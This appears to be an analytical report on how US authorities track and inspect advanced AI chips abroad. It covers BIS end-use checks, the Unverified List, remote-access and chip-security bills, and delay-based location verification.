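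BIS's November 2026 rule puts some pressure on governments as well as companies. Commerce will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a worse position in the US export control system, and export bans on the foreign companies or people involved. BIS does not specify in the preamble whether refusing to admit inspectors would count as tolerating evasion, but a government that refused would find it harder to show that it was not tolerating it. The threat is probably most credible where a country's economic plans depend on American GPUs, as Malaysia's increasingly do, and where Washington has no larger interest in keeping that government friendly.

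### The Unverified List

When BIS cannot complete a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List without having to show that anyone diverted goods. This public list names foreign parties whose "bona fides", meaning their legitimacy and reliability as recipients of American goods, BIS could not confirm. A company may have refused a visit, failed to produce the goods, or not been at its stated address.

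Listing has three main effects under section 744.15 of the EAR and related provisions:

- Exporters can no longer use licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let some controlled goods move without an individual licence, for shipments involving the company.
- For goods that need no licence, the exporter must first get a signed statement from the company about what the goods are for. In it, the company also agrees to cooperate with end-use checks and to hand over records.
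- Exporters must report every shipment from the United States in the government's electronic export system, however small its value.

A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods. The Entity List is a heavier sanction. Foreign parties on it need a licence for most or all items covered by US export rules, and BIS often presumes that it will refuse their applications.

For AI chips, the Unverified List matters most at data centres with the fewest obligations. A data centre in Japan that does not need a licence to buy GPUs has never agreed to an inspection. If it refused a check and BIS added it to the list, its suppliers would need its signed agreement to future checks before sending more chips without a licence. BIS can therefore use the list to obtain consent that it had no earlier way to get. Listing adds much less at a site in Malaysia that already needs a licence for each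 shipment, because BIS could refuse the next application.

BIS removes a company from the list once a check has verified its bona fides, so a company that cooperates can get off the list fairly quickly. But an operator that already has all the chips it wants has no incentive to get off the list.

### China's record and the two 60-day deadlines

Chinese companies have often been unable to accept a visit even if they wanted to. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, American officials arrange end-use visits through China's Ministry of Commerce, whose officials go with them. No visit takes place unless the ministry schedules it. Checks in China largely stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, while American exports continued. In February 2022, BIS put 33 Chinese parties on the Unverified List.

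On 7 October 2022, the same day it issued its first broad chip controls, BIS set deadlines for foreign governments that prevent end-use checks. A government would have 60 days from BIS's request to allow the check. After that, BIS would begin adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government still prevented the check for another 60 days after the listing, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List. BIS also amended the EAR to clarify that a host government's sustained lack of cooperation can be grounds for adding a company to the Entity List.

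BIS added 31 more Chinese parties to the Unverified List that day, among them Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of flash memory. The Chinese ministry then began to allow more visits. BIS removed about two dozen Chinese parties from the list in December 2022 after successful checks, and another 27 in August 2023. Russia did not allow more visits, and BIS moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List in December 2022.

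The timing makes it likely that the deadlines changed Beijing's behaviour, although China was also ending its pandemic restrictions during those months. The policy unfairly punishes a company for its government's decision, but that is also why it can work, because a Chinese manufacturer that needs American parts has a strong reason to press the ministry for a visit. Russia had little left to lose, as the United States had already cut off most of the relevant trade after the invasion of Ukraine.

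The same pressure would probably work less well for AI data centres. The two waiting periods add up to at least 120 days, and a company can move a rack of GPUs out of a building in an afternoon. The Chinese ministry also schedules and attends the visits, which gives the site plenty of warning. If a Chinese company obtained chips without a licence, BIS may not know which address to ask to visit.

### Why renting out a chip was not an export

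All these powers depend on someone exporting, reexporting or transferring an item that is subject to the EAR. A cloud customer receives no item. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes how BIS applied the old definition of an export to cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions.

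In the 2009 opinion, BIS decided that when a customer uses rented computers to create controlled technology and then downloads it abroad, the customer, not the provider, is the exporter. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as exporting it to that person's home country. In 2011, BIS decided that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences for foreign IT workers who could see customers' controlled data on its network because, by the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, the provider was not the exporter of that data. In the 2014 opinion, BIS found that letting customers use software online was not an export of the software as long as they did not download it.

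Latham & Watkins points out that the opinions are specific to their facts, deal mainly with the provider's responsibilities, and were not meant as a complete set of rules for the cloud. None of them concerned a Chinese company renting 36,000 GPUs to train a language model. But an industry developed on the understanding that selling computing power is not exporting, and BIS left that understanding in place for nearly 18 years.

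The opinions do not rule out controls on what the customer takes away. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled certain advanced model weights, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed that control. Outside the terms of particular licences, BIS's main legal basis for asking what a foreign data centre does for its Chinese tenants is therefore the chips themselves.

### A control on the chips instead of the service

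The November rule uses that basis by controlling the chips that go to a data centre with large Chinese customers, not the renting itself. BIS has long controlled ordinary goods in this way when it knows they are meant for a dangerous end use, as with a pump bound for a missile factory. The November rule is new in treating a service to someone else as the end use.

This approach has a strong legal basis when a seller ships new GPUs to an operator with a known Chinese tenant, because an item crosses a border. The basis is weaker when an operator that already has the GPUs signs such a tenant. BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. The operator could reply that the GPUs have not moved, that it is still their user, and that its business is still selling computing power, which BIS had said was not an export. The text of the EAR favours BIS, since it counts a change of end use as a transfer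 even if nothing moves, but the older opinions give the operator's argument some support.

A court may not settle the point for a long time. Johnson reported that Commerce relied on the 2018 act to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. The act also exempts BIS's export control work from most of the law companies normally use to challenge federal rules. The question may not reach a judge until BIS accuses an operator of a violation, and most operators would rather apply for a licence than defend such a case.

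### The dispute over earlier deployments

In its rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says exporters already needed a licence to export advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China, another D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's statements about earlier data centres with Chinese remote users contestable.

Much may depend on the word "for". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary of the October 2023 rule, describes a licence requirement for exports "to any company headquartered in" one of these places. When a Malaysian operator buys servers and rents them to ByteDance, the servers go to the Malaysian operator, but they are arguably for ByteDance. If that is enough to require a licence, a seller who knew about the tenant has needed one since November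 2023, and some of the largest cloud deals in Southeast Asia were illegal. Otherwise, those deals were legal until 19 November 2026.

The evidence favours the operators. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that US controls did not previously bar data centres from providing remote access. BIS's announcement described the rule as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the controls on physical shipments, which implies that the two were treated differently before. Senator Dave McCormick, who wants tighter controls, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for training models on rented chips.

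BIS does have a narrower argument, based on older controls. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could need a licence if the seller knew that the provider would train models for Chinese parties and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These controls covered some remote use, but they depended on a military purpose that a seller would rarely know about, and they do not make an ordinary commercial tenancy illegal. The outcome of the dispute determines whether an auditor can treat a 2025 ByteDance contract as evidence of a violation or only as useful background.

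### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by giving BIS power over remote access itself. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, after an earlier version it passed in September 2024 stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current bill in April 2025. McCormick introduced a Senate companion, S. 3519, in December 2025 with the Democrat Ron Wyden and one other senator from each party.

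The bill would add remote access to the activities that the government can control under the 2018 act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require licences for remote access and penalise violations, as Wise (2026) explains for the law firm Crowell & Moring. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network and from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition includes access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", which is a lower bar than the "knowledge" in the November rule. The wording leaves unclear whether the customer or the cloud provider has to be negligent.

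The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote regulations saying which items, customers and uses need a licence. Those regulations could cover only large clusters of GPUs, or much of the software and equipment that people use over networks. According to Latham & Watkins, the Senate text mentions training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights, which may indicate where BIS would start.

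The bill would help auditing most at sites where the chips need no licence. BIS could license the rental of the chips and attach conditions, such as keeping usage logs or admitting inspectors, without waiting for the operator to buy or transfer hardware. The bill could also cover GPUs inside the United States. The November rule on overseas data centres does not apply when a Chinese company rents a cluster in Virginia, because no chip leaves the country. The bill would still not give BIS officers the right to enter a data centre in Malaysia.

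The Senate Banking Committee had the bill in March 2026, and there is no public sign that it has moved since. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Before the November rule, Latham & Watkins gave it a "fair chance" of eventually becoming law, but the rule gives senators a reason to wait and see whether BIS can manage without the bill.

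A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced it in June 2026. Providers may need this permission because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids them from volunteering customer records to the government.

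## Finding the chips: sales records, shipping data and location checks

BIS needs an address before it can ask to visit a site, and no general rule requires companies to tell it which data centre holds which chips. It has to work this out from export paperwork, licence files, company sales records, foreign customs data and tips. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter chip controls, wrote that the United States had "no effective oversight over where AI chips go after being exported". That was fair for most of the chips then abroad, largely because of where companies make them.

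### Why most AI chips never appear in a US export filing

A company that ships goods out of the United States usually has to describe them in the government's Automated Export System if one type of good in the shipment is worth more than $2,500 or if the shipment needs a licence. The filing names the exporter, the buyer and the destination country, and lists the type, quantity and value of the goods and any licence number. BIS can search these filings, so it has a record of, for example, a server built in California and sent to Malaysia.

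A chip made and assembled in Asia normally has no US export filing to search, because the filing requirement covers goods leaving the United States. If TSMC makes a GPU in Taiwan and another company builds it into a rack in Johor, Malaysia, the GPU never enters the United States. Its shipment to Malaysia is a reexport, which may need a licence but not a US export filing.

| Route of the GPU | US export filing | BIS licence record |
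|---|---|---|
| Made in Taiwan, built into a server in Asia, installed in Malaysia before 19 November 2026 | No | Usually none |
| Same route since 19 November 2026, buyer not American | No | Yes |
| Same route since 19 November 2026, buyer American | No | None, but the exemption carries reporting duties |
| Made in Taiwan, built into a server in the United States, sent to Malaysia | Yes | Depends on the date and the buyer |
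| H200 tested in a US laboratory, sent to China | Yes | Yes |
| Moved secretly from Malaysia to China | No | No |

H200s for China are the main exception among chips made in Asia. They must stop at an American laboratory, which also lets the United States collect a 25% tariff, as Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Each shipment should therefore produce a filing when it leaves the country. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, so the best-documented route in the trade was still unused at that point.

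A GPU can also leave the United States as an unfinished part. If TSMC makes a wafer in Arizona and sends it to Taiwan for packaging, the export filing lists a wafer going to Taiwan and does not show where the finished chip will go.

Where a filing exists, it shows BIS the buyer the exporter named on the day of departure, who may be a reseller. The form doesn't include GPU serial numbers, and nobody updates it when a server is later moved, so it is mostly useful for finding the first address to visit.

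### Licences that nobody uses

Licence files cover some of the foreign-made chips that export filings miss, because applicants must tell BIS the recipient and quantity. Under the November 2026 rule, licence files should cover many more of these chips.

Only about half of approved export licences are ever used, according to Matt Borman, who left BIS in early 2025 after more than two decades there (Export Compliance Daily, *Former Official*, 2025). A count of the chips on approved licences would therefore probably include many that were never shipped. Borman said that BIS only got a good view of what was actually leaving under its licences in George W. Bush's second term, and called this "a huge inflection point".

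That improvement helps little with a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia, since there is no US export record to compare with the licence. For such shipments, BIS has to make the exporter report each delivery, which it can do through a licence condition.

### What the companies know

Sales records are the best source for tracing chips made in Asia, but they are split among several companies. Nvidia knows which direct customer bought a chip, the server maker knows which machine it went into, a distributor may know who bought the machine, and the operator knows which rack it is in. Someone with all these records could follow a serial number from the factory to the data centre. BIS can subpoena Nvidia's records, but the other companies are often foreign, and if one reseller lies about its customer, the rest of the trail leads to the wrong place.

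Nvidia's account of chip diversion has changed. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a commentary on the ChinaTechNews site, contrasts two statements by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. The weight is weak evidence against diversion, because freight companies move objects that heavy every day. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips in them, through leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain.

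The commentary attributes Nvidia's ignorance to its business model, which let it sell to everyone without knowing where the chips ended up. The Institute for Progress goes further, arguing that American chip companies profit indirectly from smuggling and so have little reason to look for it. Nvidia has some commercial reasons to know where its products are, because it supports and repairs them, but a buyer with a smuggled server is unlikely to ask for help under its real name.

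### Foreign customs data

When a server crosses a border openly, at least one country has a customs declaration for it, even if the server never enters the United States. Borman thinks BIS most needs this information next. He said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the next turning point would be to know "what's leaving third countries and where is it going".

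BIS doesn't control those records. Some governments publish or sell data on individual shipments, while others release only monthly totals for broad types of goods. International customs codes also put AI servers in the same categories as ordinary computers, so an analyst has to find the chip's name in the description of the goods or guess from the price. A smuggler can hide the name by writing "computer parts" on the form instead.

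Monthly totals can at least help investigators decide where to look. If Malaysia imports many more servers than its data centres can power, the surplus has probably gone elsewhere. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so the planned 500-rack ByteDance cluster would need about 60 megawatts before cooling, a load that would be hard to hide from an electricity company. The method works poorly during a building boom, when servers may sit in a warehouse for months waiting for a grid connection. It also misses transfers within Malaysia.

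### Tips and intelligence

A warehouse worker or a cheated business partner can tell BIS what it couldn't learn from plausible paperwork, such as that the named buyer doesn't exist. But tips are very uneven, since they depend on somebody noticing a problem and wanting to report it. They often arrive after the chips have gone.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, as introduced, would reward people who report violations of the chip controls. The Senate passed an amended version by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and it was then "held at the desk", according to the bill's page on the tracker wtfvote.us. Rewards would probably work best against organised smuggling, which needs drivers, brokers and clerks, and less well against a data centre whose few informed employees are all paid to stay quiet.

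US intelligence agencies can intercept messages and watch buildings by satellite, and Tang and Tran ask whether these agencies are now better placed than anyone else to make enforcement credible. But an agency may not want to reveal how it learned a fact, in which case BIS has to establish that fact from other evidence before using it openly against a company.

### The state of BIS's own systems

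In late 2022, BIS was badly equipped to combine these sources. Its analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, according to CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, which drew on interviews with current and former staff. The main government databases for monitoring trade could do only a fraction of what the analysts needed, and they crashed routinely. Former officials said the Russian or Chinese military could set up a shell company in days, while BIS might take years to expose it.

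CSIS wanted Congress to give BIS about $25 million a year for five years to modernise its technology. Based on the results of similar projects at other agencies, it estimated that relatively modest investments could make analysts five to ten times as productive. It gave the example of software that could detect when a supposed tractor maker in Eastern Europe had the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian army. The same kind of search could link a new server buyer in Johor to a reseller in Shenzhen.

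The government has made progress since then. The Justice and Commerce Departments set up a Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023, partly to combine data analysis with intelligence on illegal exports. Borman described a "significant step up" in BIS's use of advanced analytics during the Biden administration, but said it needed much more. In his reported remarks, he didn't name the tools or explain what BIS can now do with them, and as a former senior official he was partly judging his own work. His account is enough to show that the description of BIS relying on Google and Excel is out of date, but not that BIS can track a chip from Taiwan to a server rack in Malaysia.

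Better software can't search records that BIS doesn't have. Matching names, addresses and phone numbers has become far easier since 2022, so missing data from third countries probably now limits BIS more than poor tools do. Even in 2022, CSIS found that analysts were identifying more suspicious companies than BIS had staff to inspect.

### How many chips have gone astray

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so published figures are either modelled estimates or partial tallies. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, used reported smuggling cases and other indirect evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. With a range that wide, BIS can't tell whether smuggling is a minor problem or a large part of China's supply.

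The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. It put the price of a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs at roughly half a million dollars, so $1 billion would buy about 16,000 GPUs. At that pace, about 65,000 would enter China in a year, which is within the range for 2024, though these chips were newer and more powerful. The $13.4 million in shipments that C4ADS documented over three years is far smaller than either figure, which supports its view that it found only a small part of the trade.

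A few disputed cases could change any total. If a quarter of the $4.6 billion of hardware Megaspeed imported had gone to China, that alone would exceed the Financial Times figure.

Chinese companies could also legally rent computing power on a scale similar to estimated smuggling. If all 140,000 smuggled chips in the median estimate were H100s, they would total about 2.2 billion TPP, while a single cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would total 1.44 billion. Even perfect information about where chips are would have left this legal source open, at least until the November 2026 rule.

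### How a chip can report its location

All of the sources so far record where somebody said a chip was going. Location verification instead gets evidence from the chip itself, using the time a signal takes to reach it and come back. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* describes the basic method, and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, has proposed having the chips answer cryptographic challenges, according to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025). A check would go roughly like this:

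1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key, which can verify the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
2. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and verifies the signature, which identifies the chip. Because the number was new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
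5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion is simple. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km in a glass fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways:

greatest distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, and network equipment and the chip itself take time to respond. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the radius.

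Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, so a signal through fibre would need at least 20 milliseconds for the round trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server, so it can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. A radio link can be about one and a half times as fast as fibre, but that would only widen the circle to 1,500 km. However, the 1,000 km circle also includes peninsular Malaysia and large parts of Indonesia, so the reply doesn't show that the chip is in Johor. Using more servers narrows the area, since the chip has to be inside every server's circle.

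The method is much weaker near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China on its own. Tang and Tran report that early demonstrations were accurate to a few hundred miles, which is too coarse for northern Vietnam but good enough for Malaysia.

### What a fast reply proves

An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. With little effort, the check would clear most chips that are where they should be and leave a list of doubtful ones. If 99% of the 36,000 GPUs in the planned Malaysian cluster replied quickly, BIS would have 360 to ask about instead of 36,000.

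Tang and Tran describe this as triage, which is probably right. A chip that stops responding may be on its way to Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, switched off or in a building that its owner keeps off the internet. Somebody still has to find out which, by asking the operator or counting the hardware in person.

The evidence also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip and on the landmark servers being secure, because a stolen key could let another machine answer in the chip's place. If checks are monthly, a chip can be moved between them. A fast reply also does not identify who is using the chip.

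### What Nvidia offers

BIS once tried to encourage location verification by rewarding companies that used it. The AI Diffusion Rule required national validated end users to have a way to verify their chips' locations, and mentioned delay-based checks as one option. The Institute for Progress wanted BIS to extend the idea by loosening controls on chips that supported location verification. But the incentive disappeared when BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

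Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, which data-centre owners can use to monitor the condition and performance of their GPUs. It also uses server data and communication delays to judge whether the chips are at an authorised location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software was optional at first, which limited its value against smuggling because smugglers could choose not to install it.

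On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are younger cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, such as the owner of the planned ByteDance cluster. The requirement is one of the more useful steps any company has taken, because it covers the operators BIS knows least about and Nvidia can enforce it by refusing to sell them more chips.

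The tool's coverage is still modest, at more than 100,000 GPUs, or about three clusters the size of the one planned for ByteDance. By comparison, the Institute for Progress counted 1.3 million chips in a single set of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H20 in 2025. Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026 that the location feature seemed to work only on Blackwell chips, which would leave out the H100 and H200. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't make clear whether owners have to add the tool to older equipment. Nvidia also plans to keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

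Nvidia, which sells the chips, owns the results of the location checks, and a check that finds a missing GPU may also reveal that Nvidia sold to the wrong customer. BIS can subpoena the data, but it first has to know there is something to ask for. Regular reports to BIS of chips that fail the check or stop responding would be more useful than the right to demand records later.

### Back doors, privacy and feasibility

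The main security objection is that a chip built to respond to someone other than its owner is easier to attack or switch off. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill of that name, replies that the bill's text bars anyone from reading it as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia also says that its own software can't disable a chip.

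This answers the kill-switch concern better than the rest of the objection. Any new software that communicates with an outside server can contain mistakes, whatever the law says about its purpose. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the bill addressed this by directing the Commerce Secretary to ensure that the required mechanisms don't introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. The instruction is sensible, but carrying it out would take security engineers as well as export lawyers.

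Supporters say that a location check doesn't let the government watch what customers are doing. That is true of the basic check, in which the server receives only the chip's identity and response time. A broader monitoring tool like Fleet Intelligence collects more, including the condition of the hardware and how it is running, so the same privacy argument doesn't automatically apply to it. CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits for sites that can't connect to the internet for security reasons.

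Opponents have also doubted that location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

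Foster supports the bill, so his recollection alone is weak evidence. But independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia has since decided to require a class of customers to use a location tool, which makes it hard to argue that the idea is infeasible. It is still uncertain how well the technology would hold up against a well-funded opponent, but that is a much higher standard than working at all.

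Foreign buyers may object to tracking even if the technology is sound. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking. Tang and Tran warn that every added layer of monitoring gives other countries another reason to build their own chips. Supporters of tracking reply that BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips were. That argument is plausible for a country like Malaysia, which now needs licences for Nvidia's GPUs and has no close substitute for them, but much less convincing for China, which was already trying to replace American chips.

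### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the wtfvote.us page *Chip Security Act*. The committee's text gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

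Despite the bill's reputation, that mechanism doesn't have to be technical. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July of that year, listed several kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certifications by an American-headquartered company that it can account for all the chips and has kept secure control of them
- location checks using signals to a trusted landmark server
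- other mechanisms that the Secretary determines

Commerce decides which verification methods to require. It could carry out the act without using signal timing to locate chips, and a company like Microsoft might comply by providing a certificate about its own hardware. A stricter amendment, drafted in August 2025, would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before a chip could be exported or transferred (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The looser wording lets BIS choose what suits each site, such as audits for one that is offline, but it also gives the industry a year to lobby over that choice.

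Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also complains that the audits are only "periodic", which need not mean random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them, and that the deadlines are too long. Legis1, a site that follows legislation, gives the deadline for the main requirement as 180 days, but the committee's text gives a year. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise but is right about notice, and Commerce could fix that in its regulations without waiting for Congress. Commerce could also move faster, since the year is a maximum.

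The act is now close to becoming law. It is in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other chip bills. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signed off on them in the week of Huang's hearing. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the House published the text on 8 December 2026 and could vote that week. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that the bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so the act has a much better chance than it had as a separate bill, though neither chamber had held its final vote as of 9 December.

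If the law keeps the one-year limit and President Trump signs it in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply to a chip already in Malaysia only when someone next reexported or transferred it. An owner that kept its GPUs and never changed their use could continue running them without any security mechanism, and a smuggler would be unlikely to add one.

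## Visiting a site: how an end-use check works

Once BIS has an address, it can ask to send US officials there for an end-use check. Before BIS decides on a licence application, they can make a pre-licence check to see whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. After delivery, they can make a post-shipment verification to see whether the goods are there and being used as permitted. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, counts 1,786 post-shipment verifications and only 54 pre-licence checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it visited the buyer beforehand for fewer than one application in 500.

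Pre-licence checks could be very useful for data centres. An officer can see whether a building has the power and cooling for the servers its owner wants, and BIS can still refuse the licence without having to recover any chips. But officers can count the chips only if they visit after delivery.

### Choosing whom to visit

Export compliance specialists at BIS choose the targets. They search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, then ask a supervisor to approve each check. BIS gives them targeting guidance every year, but many seem not to have followed it. For its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who selected checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Most did not know about the guidance or did not use it. One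 searched shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. They went through millions of records using manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

Large orders of AI servers should be easier to spot than the small electronic parts that Russia buys, because a specialist can sort shipments by value. But this method only works for servers with a US export filing, and servers built in Asia usually don't have one.

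Before a visit, the specialist tries to get the licence and its conditions, the export filing, the invoice, the transport documents and a description of the goods from the exporter. For a data centre, the specialist should also ask for serial numbers, because an officer can't identify the exported servers from an invoice that lists only "500 servers".

### Who goes, and who hears about it first

Export control officers based at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. BIS also sends pairs of special agents from the United States on trips of about two weeks, under its Sentinel Program. If neither is available, it asks embassy staff to do the check, either from the State Department or from the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes American exports.

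*Export Controls*, a 2025 Government Accountability Office report, examined how these checks work for firearms exports. BIS guidance calls for a pre-licence check within 14 days of the request and a post-shipment verification within 60. Sentinel teams have to plan their trips weeks ahead, so they rarely make pre-licence checks. They also generally travel only between May and September, after BIS has received its annual budget.

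Embassy staff can go sooner, but they usually have no investigative experience, and BIS officials described asking for their help as requesting a "favor". Embassy staff may also have a conflict of interest. Trade officers took part in 14 firearms checks in fiscal 2021–2023, and in 11 of these the officer was also responsible for recruiting foreign businesses to attend an American gun show. The same conflict could arise with chips if a trade officer introduced a foreign cloud company to an American server maker and later had to inspect the cloud company's purchases.

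BIS can reach Malaysia's data centres fairly easily because it has an officer in Singapore, across the strait from Johor. Exports to Brazil also need licences under the November rule, but in October 2024 Brazil was not in any officer's area. That may have changed. By July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas, according to its head, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

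Most officers come from law enforcement, and they check goods ranging from firearms to semiconductors. GAO found that BIS gave new officers no job-specific training and that their handbook dated from 2016, though BIS was updating it. An investigator who can spot a false invoice may not know how to tell whether a GPU is genuine, so BIS would benefit from sending an engineer to large data centres.

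The specialist notifies the host government, the company or both, and the officer arranges the date through the US embassy. Because the host government must consent to the visit, surprise inspections are rarely possible.

### How BIS classes the result

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

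| Rating | Meaning | Example at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The user is complying with the licence and the regulations | The officer finds the servers in permitted use |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of a violation | Records show that the owner sent servers to China |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | The owner closes a room, or nobody can explain where some servers went |

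An unfavourable rating should lead to an investigation, and either of the two worse ratings should put the company on an internal watch list. BIS can also put a company with an unverified rating on its public Unverified List. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, a proposal to increase the number of officers, Kamlager-Dove (2026) warned that inconclusive or failed checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake. A check on a data centre could easily be inconclusive if the landlord or a tenant refused to open a room.

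The evidence behind a rating is often missing. The Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 of the checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that specialists had left shipping records or other evidence out of the case system for 111 of them. For seven, the specialists could not find any documents, including the trip report. At a data centre, the most useful record is a list of the serial numbers the officer saw and where each server was, because without it the next officer can't tell whether anything has moved.

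Some checks never happen even after BIS approves them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. BIS had left 99 of them open in its system and never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors and have agreed to monitor each check from approval to closure.

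### How many checks BIS makes

| Fiscal year | End-use checks worldwide | Countries | Post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 together | 2,988 | Not published | 300 |
| 2024 | Over 1,440 | 60 | 174 |
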